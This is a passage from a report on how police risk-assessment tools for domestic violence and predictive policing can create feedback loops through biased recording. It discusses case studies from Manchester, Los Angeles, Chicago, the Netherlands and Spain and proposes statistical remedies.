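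In Manchester, the police recorded a violent repeat within a year after 6.7% of first calls and 28.8% of calls from couples with at least seven earlier calls. Much of that difference must be real, because some men attack again and again, but nobody can tell from the police data how much of it arises because some women are more willing to call. In the 2022 model, the most influential neighbourhood feature was the number of domestic abuse incidents the police had recorded there in the past two years, so a woman's score can be affected even by her neighbours' willingness to call.

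The models can also learn from what officers leave out. Manchester officers could leave questions on the form unanswered, and in the forest trained on DASH answers, a missing answer about strangulation predicted later violence better than "yes" or "no" did. Perhaps women in the most danger were unwilling to answer, or officers gave up on the form in chaotic situations. Either way, the weight given to a missing answer depends on how officers filled in the form at the time. If the force trained them to ask every question, that weight would become wrong and the developer would have to retrain the model.

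The 2022 study contains a rare sign that recording depends on how serious a case seems. Officers had entered the victim's ethnicity in only 66% of cases, and the cases without an entry had fewer high-risk ratings and less recorded harm later. Turner and colleagues suspect that officers filled in the box less often when they thought a case was minor. If so, officers treated the ethnicity box much as the invented officers treated the jealousy question, and the harm rate among women whose ethnicity was recorded is too high.

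This complicates the study's fairness tests, which compared the model with officers' ratings for each ethnic group and for richer and poorer areas. For every group, the model caught a larger share of the victims who were later harmed, and more of its flags were correct. Its results still differed between groups. Some difference is unavoidable, because an imperfect model cannot give groups with different rates of recorded harm equal shares of victims caught, false alarms and correct flags at the same time. The tests also treat recorded harm as the truth, so if women in one group rarely report further attacks, the model could underrate their risk and still pass.

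Criminal history has a similar problem, because a charge partly reflects how the police responded. The strongest predictors in the 2022 model came mainly from the man's past, including charges. Turner and colleagues point out that Black people in England and Wales were 9.5 times as likely as White people to be stopped and searched. Counting only serious crimes would probably be fairer, but few men have a serious charge, and the researchers found that counting all charges predicted better.

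*Algorithmic policing* (Marciniak, 2022) describes an English force's score that estimates which offenders will reoffend. The score includes only offences that led to a conviction or are still before the courts. Its developers hoped this would limit bias from police records, but Marciniak did not test whether it does. Courts can only convict people the police have caught, so leaving out other offences can't remove bias that comes from where officers look.

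Grogger's and Turner's studies found that a scale refitted to old cases mostly doesn't repeat the officers' errors, at least those that later recorded violence can expose. The studies can't show what happens in the next round, because nobody was using the models when the police collected the data. A force that started using one would visit flagged women more often and might learn of more incidents. The next version would count those incidents both as earlier calls and as repeats that seem to confirm the score. Testing for this effect requires a tool that police have used.

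### The Los Angeles patrol trial

The best field test of how a prediction affects police records is a randomised trial of patrol software in Los Angeles. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed the arrests. Between November 2011 and January 2013, officers in three police divisions got a daily map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet by 500 feet, and patrolled them when they had time. An algorithm picked the boxes on randomly chosen days and a police analyst picked them on the other days, but the officers didn't know which. The algorithm was the same type that Lum and Isaac used in their Oakland simulation.

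The total number of arrests in each division was about the same whether or not the algorithm had chosen that day's boxes, and so were the proportions of Black, Latino and White people among those arrested. Inside the boxes, however, arrests roughly doubled on days when the algorithm had chosen the locations.

| Division | Arrests in analysts' boxes | Arrests in algorithm's boxes | Arrests per 100 reported crimes, analysts | Arrests per 100 reported crimes, algorithm |
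|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

The algorithm's boxes also had two to three times as many reported crimes. Arrests per reported crime stayed about the same in two divisions and fell in Foothill. The simplest explanation is that the algorithm chose places with more crime and officers behaved there much as they would elsewhere. This is evidence against the idea that a warning on a map makes officers arrest people more readily, at least for the kinds of crime in the trial.

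The result for ethnic groups is weaker than it sounds. In Southwest, 71 of the 102 people arrested in the analysts' boxes were Black (70%), compared with 158 of 208 in the algorithm's boxes (76%). Chance could easily produce that difference, but with so few arrests, the data are also compatible with the algorithm raising the Black share by up to 17 percentage points. The trial also compared the algorithm with human analysts, so it wouldn't show whether both sent officers to the same minority neighbourhoods too often.

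The trial's design also makes it hard to detect a loop that builds up slowly. The same neighbourhoods had algorithm days and analyst days in random order, and crimes from both kinds of day went into the same records. If patrols on algorithm days distorted those records, the distortion would affect the maps for both kinds of day. The trial therefore tests only the step from a prediction to that day's arrests, not the effect of many rounds.

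Even that step leaves out the most worrying input. The algorithm used reports of burglary, car theft and theft from cars, which mostly come from victims, so an extra arrest in a box didn't feed back into it. Brantingham and colleagues write that the results might be worse for a system that used arrests, personal information or offences that officers can choose to ignore. A questionnaire about partner violence uses personal information, and its answers depend on the officer's questions.

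Brantingham and Mohler also worked on the original evaluation of the trial. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) describes that evaluation as co-written by developers of predictive policing software. The developers' involvement is a reason to want an independent replication, although the random choice of days limits how much the researchers' interests could have affected the result.

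### The Chicago list

Saunders and colleagues studied a tool that is closer to a risk scale because it scored people. In March 2013, the Chicago police gave their district commanders a list of the 426 people they considered most at risk of involvement in gun violence. A statistical model estimated each person's risk of being murdered from how often the police had arrested them together with someone who was later killed, or with an associate of such a person. The police operations centre then adjusted the list using its own intelligence.

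The researchers compared these 426 people with others who had similar scores and arrest records but weren't on the list. Over the following year, the people on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting.

Commanders had little guidance on what to do with the list. In seven of the 22 districts, they sent officers to contact the people on it, often at home. In ten, officers were supposed to make contact if they noticed someone on it, and the other five did some of both. Saunders and colleagues suggest that some officers may have used the list to look for suspects in unsolved shootings. If so, a man on the list would be more likely to end up with an arrest on his record than a man who was not on it but was equally likely to have fired a gun.

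The feedback-loop argument depends on evidence like this, about whether a person's score changes his later record. A developer who checked the list against later arrests for shootings would conclude that it had picked the right people, even if the list had caused some of the arrests. But the men on the list may have been more dangerous to begin with. After the matching, their average score was still 269, against 209 in the comparison group. The researchers adjusted for this difference, but they couldn't adjust for anything staff at the operations centre knew about a man that wasn't in the data.

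Whether those arrests affected a later version of the list remains an open question. The score counted joint arrests, so extra arrests of people on the list could have created new links and raised their friends' scores. By 2016 the developers were on their fourth version of the model, but Saunders and colleagues evaluated only the first. Comparing the scores successive versions gave the same people would show whether the extra arrests had any effect.

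A list can produce much more police contact than Chicago's apparently did. The Markup (2021) describes one that led sheriff's deputies to make more than 12,500 checks on the people it named. At least one in ten of those people were minors, many with only one or two earlier arrests. Every visit gives deputies another chance to find something to record.

Chicago's records had problems before the list existed. In *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (2019), Richardson, Schultz and Crawford looked at 13 US places that used or developed predictive tools while under official investigation or court supervision for unlawful policing. They consider Chicago a clear case because data from that period went directly into the city's system. Their study covers the start of the loop, where police misconduct enters the data. They didn't rerun any tool without the suspect records, so they can't show how much those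 records changed the predictions.

### The Dutch violence score

The Dutch police built a belief about ethnicity directly into a risk score. Starting in 2014, they used a tool called RTI-G to identify people who might become violent. Its score was based on gender, age and criminal record, and at first also on ethnic background (NL Times, *Police no longer use algorithm that predicts who will become violent*, 2023).

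A member of parliament, citing the investigative website Follow the Money, said that an Antillean background counted for as much in the score as three violent offences in the past year. The justice minister didn't dispute this in her reply (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Temmink (SP)*, 2023). She said that the police had removed ethnicity from the score in 2017 and that ethnicity should play no part in such an assessment.

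Here, people corrected a belief by deleting the ethnicity item, without any retraining. The minister said in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Dekker-Abdulaziz (D66)* (2023) that the algorithm did not learn by itself, so new records couldn't have changed its weights. An automatic refit might not have removed ethnicity. If officers stopped and searched Antillean men more often, the records would contain more of their offences, and an Antillean background could have appeared to predict violence.

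A loop was still possible after ethnicity was removed. DutchNews' *Police to stop using algorithm to predict violent behaviour* (2023) reports that the people selected could face more frequent arrests and body searches. According to the same parliamentary question, the score also gave points for illegal possession of a weapon in the past year. A man whom officers search often is more likely to be caught with a weapon, so he gets more points, which can lead to more searches. This loop works through one person's record, like the repeated court assessments in Laufer's model, and doesn't require the weights to change. The minister said that officers always combined the score with other information, which would weaken the loop if they corrected for how often they had searched someone.

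The police withdrew RTI-G in August 2023, a few days after Follow the Money published its investigation, because they couldn't show that it was useful, necessary or good enough. They had planned to check its validity again but dropped the idea. In Erasmus School of Law's *Police cease using algorithm that predicts future violent behaviour*, Marc Schuilenburg, a professor of digital surveillance who saw the documents behind the tool, says the police had never evaluated its effectiveness. This doesn't seem unusual. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026), a review of the research on risk profiling, found remarkably little published evidence that such tools work in practice.

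The minister was asked in parliament whether RTI-G had confirmed existing prejudices about people from poorer neighbourhoods. The minister replied that the police had never studied this and would not do so now that they had stopped using the tool. It would also be difficult to study afterwards, because the police did not keep the score reports that officers could view and have no figures on how many people RTI-G scored or what happened to those people.

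## Which cases lose when they do not fit officers' expectations

In 2018, a woman whom Valdivia and colleagues call María told the Basque police that her ex-husband was stalking her and her daughter, walking around their home and buzzing the entryphone. The police scale rated the case as low risk, but the judge who received the file, Julián García Marcos, thought the risk was high. García, who co-wrote Valdivia's paper, also described what seems to be the same case to AlgorithmWatch, saying that the man watched the house from a bench and rang the bell at night. García granted a protection order.

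The score is not surprising, because María reported no death threats and did not think her life was in danger, and the man had shown no overt violence. If he got points only for jealous or controlling behaviour and a recent separation, his total was 4 out of 48, and medium risk starts above 10. Nobody has published what this man did next, so the score may have been correct in rating him unlikely to kill or badly injure her. But the stalking had already harmed the mental health of María and her daughter, and the scale did not take that harm into account.

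A low rating can also weaken a woman's case in court. García says the suspect's lawyer can point out that the police consider the risk low. He repeatedly tried and failed to find out what the score was based on.

We know about María only through a judge who disagreed with the scale, and one case can't show how often this happens.

### How dangerous cases can disappear from the records

In the College of Policing's *Diverse perceptions and experiences of domestic abuse*, many officers and victims' advisers said officers have little time to assess risk. An officer in a hurry is probably more likely to skip questions when a case seems minor. Grogger and colleagues also found signs of selective attention, where officers use only some of the information they have.

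When officers ask a woman fewer questions, they record fewer "yes" answers, so she gets a lower score and less contact with the police. If her partner attacks her again, the police are less likely to find out, and she may not call if she felt that they dismissed her the first time. The next developer of the scale sees few recorded attacks in cases like hers and concludes that such cases are fairly safe.

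In this invented example, 10,000 women report their partners. In 9,000 cases, officers know what danger signs to look for. In the other 1,000, the man stalks or controls the woman without hitting her. In each group, one woman in five is later attacked. Because the police stay in touch with women rated high risk, they learn of 80% of the attacks on them, but only 30% of the attacks on women rated lower.

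| | Familiar cases | Unfamiliar cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Later attacked | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 |
| Attacked and rated high risk (sensitivity) | 1,350 (75%) | 20 (10%) | 1,370 (68.5%) |
| Not attacked and rated lower (specificity) | 6,120 (85%) | 760 (95%) | 6,880 (86%) |
| Rated correctly (accuracy) | 7,470 (83%) | 780 (78%) | 8,250 (82.5%) |
| Attacks in police records | 1,215 (13.5%) | 70 (7%) | 1,285 (12.9%) |

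The scale rates 82.5% of all cases correctly. In the unfamiliar group, it misses 180 of the 200 women who are attacked. It is still right 78% of the time in that group, but only because it rates almost all of the women as lower risk and most of them are not attacked.

The police records make the problem look smaller than it is. Familiar cases appear almost twice as dangerous as unfamiliar ones, although the real danger is the same. The scale appears to have caught 85% of attacks (1,096 of the 1,285 recorded), but the real figure is 68.5%. A developer who checked the groups separately would still notice that something was wrong, because the scale caught only 16 of the 70 recorded attacks in the unfamiliar group. Real groups are often too small for this check. The Eticas finding about women without children, for example, is based on 21 women.

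Protection reduces the false difference in recorded violence. If it prevented half of the attacks on women rated high risk, the recorded rates would be 7.5% and 6.2%, and most of the difference would disappear. Dangerous cases therefore drop out of the evidence mainly where the police discover more violence than they prevent. That may be common, since Black and colleagues found that the risk-assessment process in Manchester had no discernible effect on repeat violence.

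### Stalking and control without injury

María's case didn't look like what most officers consider dangerous. Robinson, Pinchevsky and Guthrie (2016), in *A Small Constellation*, asked 720 British and American officers which risk factors mattered most. The officers largely agreed on four: using or threatening to use a weapon, strangulation, an assault that causes injury, and abuse that is getting worse. María's case lacked at least the first three.

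The country an officer worked in predicted these opinions better than the officer's experience or personal background did. This suggests that officers get some of their ideas about risk from their training, their force or the forms they use. If so, officers in one force will tend to share blind spots. The survey measured opinions, though, not how officers graded real cases.

Armitage (2024), in *Policing, child protection and domestic violence and abuse*, summarises a research review that found officers tend to judge risk by a somewhat different set of factors: the victim's fear, worsening abuse, the number of earlier incidents, and alcohol and drugs. A woman who calls for the first time and seems calm would not stand out on these factors either.

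The work of Myhill and colleagues leaves little doubt that officers miss controlling behaviour, but it is less clear how much danger they miss as a result. *The Domestic Abuse, Stalking and Harassment and Honour-Based Violence (DASH) Risk Assessment* (Caulfield, Gray and colleagues, 2025) compares forms from Dyfed-Powys, a Welsh police force. Victims reported feeling isolated from family and friends on 25.9% of the forms that came before a deadly or potentially deadly attack, and on 19.6% of those from cases with no recorded further incident. The first group has only 62 forms, so the difference could be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with isolation nearly tripling the odds of such an attack.

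Better statistics alone can't solve this problem. The model that Turner and colleagues built from police records in 2022 did much better than officers, but they trained it to predict serious violent and sexual crimes. Like Myhill and colleagues, they warn that a model can't learn about coercive control that officers don't record. They also cite evidence that, in the long run, victims of coercive control are more likely to seek help than victims of physical abuse. The cases of those who go to the police may eventually enter the records, but perhaps only after years of abuse.

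### Victims with no earlier police contact

Thornton (2017), who led the Thames Valley force as chief constable, studied all 118 domestic murders, attempted murders, manslaughters and cases of grievous bodily harm with intent (deliberately causing very serious injury) there from 2007 to 2009 in *Police Attempts to Predict Domestic Murder and Serious Assaults*. In 65 of these cases (55%), the police had no record of an earlier domestic incident involving the victim since 2000. This was true of seven of the 13 murder victims, and officers had not rated any of the other six as high risk.

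Chalkley and Strang (2017), in *Predicting Domestic Homicides and Serious Violence in Dorset*, repeated the study in another English force and found instead that most victims had been in contact with the police, although eight of the 11 murder victims had not.

| Force and years | Deadly or near-deadly cases | Earlier contact or form | High risk at the last assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thames Valley, 2007–2009 | 118 | 53 (45%) | 5 of 47 with a known rating (11%) |
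| Dorset, 2009–2015 | 107 | 67 (63%) | 22 of 67 (33%) |
| Dyfed-Powys, 2016–2019 | 141 | 62 (44%) | 16 of 62 (26%) |

The Dyfed-Powys figures count offenders with an earlier DASH form, so they are not quite comparable with the others. Thornton's summary gives six high-risk ratings, but her detailed results give five.

Thornton concluded that the police could not yet predict deadly violence from earlier contacts. The Welsh results are more encouraging. Officers gave a high-risk rating to 26% of the people who later committed a deadly or near-deadly offence, but to only 5% of the comparison group, and the AUC was 0.67. Staff there tell officers about the couple's history while they are still at the scene, and a supervisor reviews each rating, which may have helped. But the comparison group contained only people with a single recorded incident, and the study left out those with two to four unless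 they later committed a deadly offence. These people are probably harder to tell apart from future killers, so the AUC may be lower in everyday police work.

If the police have had no earlier contact with a case, no officer can have misjudged it, but the victim may be at a disadvantage when first calling if the police use a tool based on past records. In Turner and colleagues' model, the strongest predictor was how recently the man had last been involved in a domestic abuse incident. In Thames Valley, men who committed deadly or near-deadly domestic violence had on average 2.5 earlier arrests for violence, compared with 3.8 for other men arrested for violence. They were also about 30 at their first such arrest, compared with 24 for the others. The Dorset data show a similar pattern. The Thames Valley comparison may exaggerate the difference, because men with many arrests were probably more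 likely to be in the comparison group. Still, a model that relies on police history will probably underestimate the risk from some dangerous men who have none.

Thornton thought a police warning marker for suicidal behaviour might help to identify such men. Officers had entered one for 19% of the deadly or near-deadly offenders and 6% of the comparison group. But she collected the data years later, so officers may have added some of the markers after the attacks. In Dorset, the marker was only about 17% more common among the deadly offenders.

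### Men, same-sex couples and relatives

Men made up 43% of the victims in Thornton's study and 33% in Dorset. Most of these men had survived a serious assault, and only two of the 13 people murdered in Thames Valley were men. These figures include violence by relatives as well as partners. Thornton suspects that DASH's designers were thinking mainly of women attacked by male partners.

The clearest evidence that the police treat male victims differently comes from Finland. Fagerlund (2021), in *Gender and Police Response to Domestic Violence*, combined police data on 410 emergency call-outs in 2015 with a survey of the officers who attended them. All the cases involved physical violence between partners or relatives.

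| | Male victims | Female victims |
|---|---|---|
| Officers recorded an offence, all cases | 40 of 83 (48%) | 240 of 327 (73%) |
| Officers recorded an offence, milder violence | 11 of 43 (26%) | 95 of 169 (56%) |
| Officers recorded an offence, severe violence | 26 of 32 (81%) | 138 of 146 (95%) |
| Officers told the victim about support services | 22 of 82 (27%) | 137 of 315 (43%) |

Officers made arrests about equally often in both groups. The gap in recorded offences matters more for a risk scale, because a developer who uses these records will find less violence against men than officers saw. Men may have been less willing to cooperate, but Finnish law allows prosecutors to bring charges for this kind of violence even if the victim doesn't want them to. The offence categories are broad, so the violence against men may also have been less serious within each one. Fagerlund's earlier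 research controlled for several other factors and still found that officers were more likely to record an offence when the victim was a woman.

This difference was measured in recording, not in risk ratings. It is harder to tell whether the scales underrate the risk from women who attack men. Studies testing police risk tools have largely left out female perpetrators, according to Palo Alto University's *Assessing Intimate Partner Abuse Risk in Female Perpetrators*. The Welsh study had forms for only 18 women who later committed a deadly or near-deadly offence, too few to analyse separately.

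The evidence is weaker still for same-sex couples. Fagerlund's data included 37 such couples, and the police response to them did not differ significantly from the response to other couples, but a real difference could easily go undetected in a group this small. Fagerlund also cites a study of 9,184 incidents in Houston, where the police were less likely to make an arrest if the couple was of the same sex. Neither study looked at risk scores.

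Turner and colleagues report risk ratings for violence between relatives, most of which involves teenagers attacking their parents. Officers rated about 1.5% of these cases as high risk, and those cases included 1.4% of the victims who later suffered serious harm. For violence between partners, the figures were about 4.2% and 3.7%. Victims of relatives were therefore less likely to get a high-risk rating, but for both groups, choosing the same number of cases at random would have identified about as many of the victims who later suffered serious harm. The study does not give separate results for older victims.

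### Migrant women and foreign suspects

Birmingham City University's *Expert warns DASH questionnaire only offers ‘snapshot’ of risks* (2025) quotes the criminologist Sarah Pemberton as saying that DASH does not reflect the experiences of victims from "the global majority", roughly those who are not white. This is an expert's opinion rather than a measurement, but it is plausible. For example, an officer who shares no language with a victim is likely to hear less about what her partner does.

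The Basque scale could have the opposite effect because of its "foreigner" item. In the first version, a Spanish man with a Spanish partner and 9 points was rated moderate risk, while a foreign man who had behaved the same way got 10 points and was rated high risk. About 175 of the 1,081 men in the original sample scored 8 or 9, so perhaps 7% or 8% scored 9, one point below the high-risk cut-off. The extra point matters less often in the current version, though it can push a man over any of three cut-offs. A Spanish man can also get the point if his wife is from Colombia.

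An extra point can have serious consequences for the man, even long after the original case. The judge receives the score in the case file, and a Spanish judge can order a suspect to stay away from the victim and her relatives, not to contact them, and not to return to the place where she lives. If he breaks the order, the police can record a new offence, which may raise his score in any later assessment.

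It is unknown whether the Basque scale overrates foreign men, because nobody has published a comparison of later violence by foreign and Spanish men with the same score. If it does, the foreign men would be violent less often than the Spanish men.

If foreign men get scores that are too high, their partners may benefit. Ana Valdivia told AlgorithmWatch that wrongly classifying a case as severe brings more resources and protection. Many of these partners are probably migrants too, so the item that is unfair to the man could partly make up for what officers fail to learn from the woman. But she may not want the restrictions, especially if the family depends on his income. If the number of officers is fixed, extra visits to her also mean fewer visits to someone else, most likely a woman whose case has a low score.

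## Ways to weaken the loop, and what the law requires

A police force can interrupt the loop at several points between the interview and the retrained scale. Some remedies only change a form or the order of two screens, while others take officers' time or require something of victims. Researchers have tested a few for other purposes, such as getting officers to agree with specialists, but not for their effect on a retrained scale.

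### Better answers

Officers' expectations have less influence on what they ask each victim if every officer reads the same questions in the same words. Myhill and colleagues trace part of the officer effect to DASH's wording. Some questions combine two ideas, such as jealousy and control, and officers paraphrase them or ask only half. The researchers suggest rewriting the questions on which officers differ most.

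A script can also make the interview worse. Leeson (2025), in *Former police officer to research domestic abuse risk assessment tools*, describes a woman whose partner has just assaulted her. A stranger in uniform sits down, logs into a phone and asks whether the incident caused an injury. Leeson calls this overwhelming and harsh, and warns that officers may believe a false "no". She would start the form with prompts to help the officer build rapport. Officers would also need permission to skip plainly unsuitable questions.

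Skipped questions do less damage if the form has a separate "not asked" entry. Officers asked about the invented trait in 90% of severe cases and 50% of the others. They recorded it in 27% of the severe cases and didn't ask in another 10%, so the true figure is between 27% and 37%. For the other cases, it is between 15% and 65%. These ranges overlap, so a developer would see that the forms can't show whether the trait is more common in severe cases. If officers entered "no" for every unasked question, the same forms would show a clear gap of 12 points.

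Myhill and colleagues saw officers tick "no" for questions they hadn't asked, even on forms with a "not stated" box, so adding such a box is not enough. A computer form could start every question at "not asked", so that officers have to click deliberately to record a "no". Supervisors could also compare some forms with body-worn video. However, police and community representatives at a workshop run by Jorgensen and colleagues doubted that supervisors would have time to review much footage, and pointed out that cameras are sometimes off.

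The form should also separate "not asked" from "refused to answer". Unpublished research by one of Myhill's co-authors suggests that forms with mostly missing or withheld answers resemble forms with many "yes" answers more than forms with many "no" answers. If so, counting missing or withheld answers as "no" lowers the scores of some women in serious danger.

### What DARA has achieved

The College of Policing designed DARA, with its simpler "how often" questions, partly to solve these problems. Wire's *Domestic abuse risk assessment* describes the 2017 pilot, in which officers in parts of three forces used DARA while comparison areas kept their existing form. The College did not choose the areas at random. Its researchers watched officers at work, interviewed them and read case files.

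The main measure was how often officers gave a case the same risk level as a researcher. *Five forces to test new domestic abuse risk assessment tool* (Root, 2018) reports that agreement rose from 57% to 71% in Sussex and from 53% to 73% in the West Midlands. The College of Policing's launch announcement, *Police better equipped to spot controlling behaviour*, gives increases of 25% and 38%. These are the same results, measured relative to the starting figures, so the 38% is a rise of 20 percentage points.

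Some of this agreement would happen by chance. If officers and researchers each graded 60% of cases standard, 30% medium and 10% high, random grades would match 46% of the time. Under these illustrative proportions, West Midlands officers went from 7 to 27 percentage points above chance, a large improvement on grades that had been only slightly better than chance.

A more important limitation is that the pilot tested whether officers' assessments were consistent with those of people with more specialist knowledge, as *Dash & DARA*, a set of questions and answers from the British domestic abuse charity SafeLives, confirms. If the specialists regard control as the main danger, a form that makes officers ask more about control will raise agreement whether or not the grades predict violence better. Jorgensen and colleagues write that DARA has better predictive validity than DASH, but they cite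 a study from 2013, nine years before the College launched DARA.

Officers recorded control more fully in the pilot, which matters for any scale that developers later build from these records. But Myhill and colleagues add that officers who identified control did not always grade the case appropriately. A developer would also have to keep DASH and DARA records apart, since a rise in recorded control after a force changes its form is weak evidence that partners have become more controlling.

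DARA has no question on sexual abuse by the partner. According to SafeLives' document, victims are often reluctant to disclose it at the first police visit, and many who do disclose it don't want officers to write it down. Forces that tested DARA saw no significant change in recorded sexual offences. But a scale built only from DARA forms couldn't give sexual coercion any weight, so its developers would have to get that information from later interviews with specialists.

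Forces have been slow to switch from DASH to DARA. The College of Policing says they should have adopted DARA or be adopting it, but 20 of 39 UK forces still used DASH in August 2025, according to Jorgensen and colleagues. To switch, each force needs a detailed plan and changes to its computer systems.

SafeLives also argued, in its response to the pilot, that any new form needs intensive training alongside it. The evidence that training works is modest. Brennan and Myhill (2017), in *Domestic Abuse Matters 2.0*, analysed questionnaires from 1,551 officers in Humberside and Suffolk before and after a one-day course on domestic abuse and coercive control. Officers' knowledge and attitudes improved only slightly in both forces, partly because many had already given good answers before the course. They filled in the second questionnaire within minutes of the course ending, so the results don't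 show what they later wrote on risk forms. Brennan and Myhill recommend comparing what trained officers write on those forms with what officers write in forces without the training.

A force could also rely less on officers' answers. CEP proposes a first screening based on criminal history, followed by a more sensitive instrument to separate true high-risk cases from false alarms. The NPCC said in August 2025 that the College did not think existing models could yet replace the interview. Officers also need the interview to find out which crimes have happened and what protection the victim wants.

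### Labels that officers don't control

Reviews of domestic killings are a good source of labels, but reviewers and police officers may fill in the forms differently, as with Spain's H-Scale. To avoid this, the same reviewers could investigate an equal number of non-fatal cases using the same kinds of sources. With the 159 Spanish killings, they would need to do 318 full reviews in total and question the relatives and friends of women who are still alive.

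Hospital records include injuries that nobody reported to the police. Jorgensen and colleagues cite work that combines police, hospital and ambulance data to find places where violence persists. Linking individual patients' records is riskier, because some women might avoid treatment if they thought the police could find out. Hospital data also show little about stalking or control.

A follow-up survey could reach more of this abuse and measure how much the police miss. Suppose 1,000 women answer a survey a year after reporting their partners, and 200 say he attacked them again. The police have a record of the attack for 80 of the 100 women who had been rated high-risk, but for only 30 of the 100 with lower ratings. The force could then estimate that it sees about 80% of attacks in the first group and 30% in the second, though with only 100 women in each group, the 30% could easily be anything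 from 21% to 39%. Interviewers would have to contact women without alerting violent partners, and the women who are hardest to reach may be in the most danger.

If a developer still wants someone to judge whether past cases were severe, second raters could do so without seeing the score, the officer's grade or the answers on the form. A rater who doesn't know that an officer ticked "very jealous" can't be influenced by the tick when deciding whether a bruise makes the case severe. For a sample as large as the original Basque one, two raters at 15 minutes a case would need about 540 hours. The raters could correct the classification, but they would still depend on what the first officer wrote in the file and would miss any threat that officer never heard about. At least one rater should come from outside the police, because two officers from the same force may share the same mistaken belief.

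### Recording the officer's judgement before the score

Officers in Spain kept VioGén's automatic risk level in about 95% of cases. Having them record their own level after the last answer, before the score appears, could show whether they agreed with the score or deferred to it. If their levels matched the score in 95% of cases, the high rate would reflect real agreement, whereas a 70% match would mean they were deferring in many of the remaining cases.

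The early grade would also show which kinds of cases officers think the scale underrates, which the Basque police don't currently record. Asking for it takes a few seconds per case and is probably the easiest remedy of all. However, the officer's judgement is not independent of the form, since the officer has just filled it in and may know which answers carry the most points. Some officers would also try to guess the score to avoid explaining a difference. Supervisors could reduce this by treating disagreement as useful information instead of an error.

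A force should also record the reason for every later change to the grade. The College of Policing already tells officers to make the rationale clear when they consider downgrading a case. Grades can change for reasons unrelated to danger. Myhill and colleagues saw officers plan to grade a low-risk case as medium so that the family would get bereavement support. Without a note of the reason, a developer would take that medium grade as a sign of danger.

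### How many low-scored cases to review

A force could learn more about the women it visits least by fully reviewing a random sample of low-scored cases, with a second interview by a specialist.

The number of reviews depends on how rare the missed cases are. If a share p of low-scored cases is actually dangerous, the chance of finding at least one in n reviews is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For a 95% chance of finding at least one missed case, n has to be about 3/p. One missed case is little evidence of why the scale misses women, so the table also gives the number of reviews needed to find about 30. If half of those 30 shared a feature, the margin of error on that share would still be about 18 percentage points.

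| Low-scored cases | Share missed | Reviews for a 95% chance of finding one | Reviews to find about 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Basque scale, score below 10 | 17.5% (140 of 801) | 16 | 170 |
| VPR5.0, below its cut-off | 8.5% (27 of 316) | 34 | 350 |
| Invented example | 1% | 299 | 3,000 |
| Killings among women the H-Scale rates low | About 1 in 30,000 | About 90,000 | About 900,000 |

Valdivia and colleagues took the Basque figures from the designers. The two VioGén rows use the scales' published sensitivity and specificity, and the last row also uses an assumed rate of one woman killed for every 10,000 who report. All the rows are based on the assumption that reviewers recognise every dangerous case. If they recognised only half, the force would need about twice as many reviews.

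Finding repeat violence through reviews is manageable. If each review took two hours, 350 would take 700 hours, less than half a year's work for one specialist. Killings are far too rare to find this way, so a force can learn about them only by working backwards from the deaths.

The force can save effort by reviewing a larger share of suspicious forms, as long as it corrects for this afterwards. Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 low-scored forms have several unasked questions, and that 10% of those cases are dangerous, compared with 1% of the other 9,000. The force would find about 10 dangerous cases in a random sample of 500 forms. If it instead reviewed 250 from each group, it would find about 27, including 25 from the incomplete forms. To estimate the total, the force counts each dangerous case from the incomplete forms four times (1,000/250) and each from the other forms 36 times (9,000/250),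 which gives about 190. The estimate for the other forms would rest on only two or three cases, so it could be far off.

### Correcting the data before retraining

The survey described above would let a developer weight each recorded attack by the inverse of the chance that the police learned of it, much like the correction to the urn model. A recorded attack on a woman rated high risk would count as 1/0.8 = 1.25 attacks, and one on a woman rated lower would count as 1/0.3 = 3.33.

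In the earlier example with 10,000 women, these were the true rates at which police learned of attacks. Weighting raises the 1,215 recorded attacks in familiar cases to 1,800 and the 70 in unfamiliar cases to 200, which gives the true attack rate of 20% in each group.

The method depends on accurate weights. If women in unfamiliar cases were less willing to call, so that the police learned of only 15% of attacks on those rated lower, the same weights would give 110 attacks instead of 200. Weighting also can't account for attacks that protection prevented, so a developer would have to estimate those separately.

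Before using a new version, the developer should check how accurate it is for different types of case, such as stalking without injury, violence by relatives and migrant victims. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a scale catches 70% of attacks in one group but only 50% in another, the developer would need about 93 recorded attacks in each group. If the police record a repeat in 13% of cases, as in Manchester, that means about 700 women per group. Smaller groups need several years of data or data from several forces.

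A force can't use repeat attacks to judge each officer's accuracy, because one officer sees too few of them. It can instead track how often each officer leaves questions unasked and how much officers' answers differ on each item. If their answers on jealousy differ more after a revision gives that item more points, the scale may be changing how they question victims. The force already has the data for this check, but it can't detect a change that affects all officers equally.

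### Keeping some cases away from the score

Medical risk scores have the same problem, because treatment prevents some of the illness they predict. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022) propose leaving a randomly chosen group of patients, the holdout set, without a score in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*. Doctors treat these patients as if the score did not exist, and the developer fits the next version using only their data.

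The researchers calculated the size of the holdout set for a score that estimates the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition in pregnancy that aspirin can help to prevent. The set has to be large enough to produce an accurate new score, but everyone in it goes without the current one. For about 400,000 pregnancies over five years, the method that minimised the expected number of cases gave a holdout set of 10,271, or about one pregnancy in 39. That estimate came partly from synthetic data. A second method gave 13,313.

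A small police force would have to hold out a larger share of its cases. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues find that, under typical conditions, the best size for a holdout set grows with the square root of the population. If the costs were the same as for pre-eclampsia, which they surely aren't, a force with 10,000 cases in five years would need a holdout set of about 1,600, or 16% of its cases. Several forces could reduce that proportion by sharing a scale.

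For a partner-violence scale, a holdout set of unscored cases would remove only part of the loop, since officers would still decide what to ask and whom to protect. In the formula with a = 12 and k = 0.5, the false gap eventually reaches 24. A developer who used only unscored cases would still find a gap of 12, because officers would still question people unequally. The gap would be larger if officers who had used the form for years applied its weights from memory, as they might.

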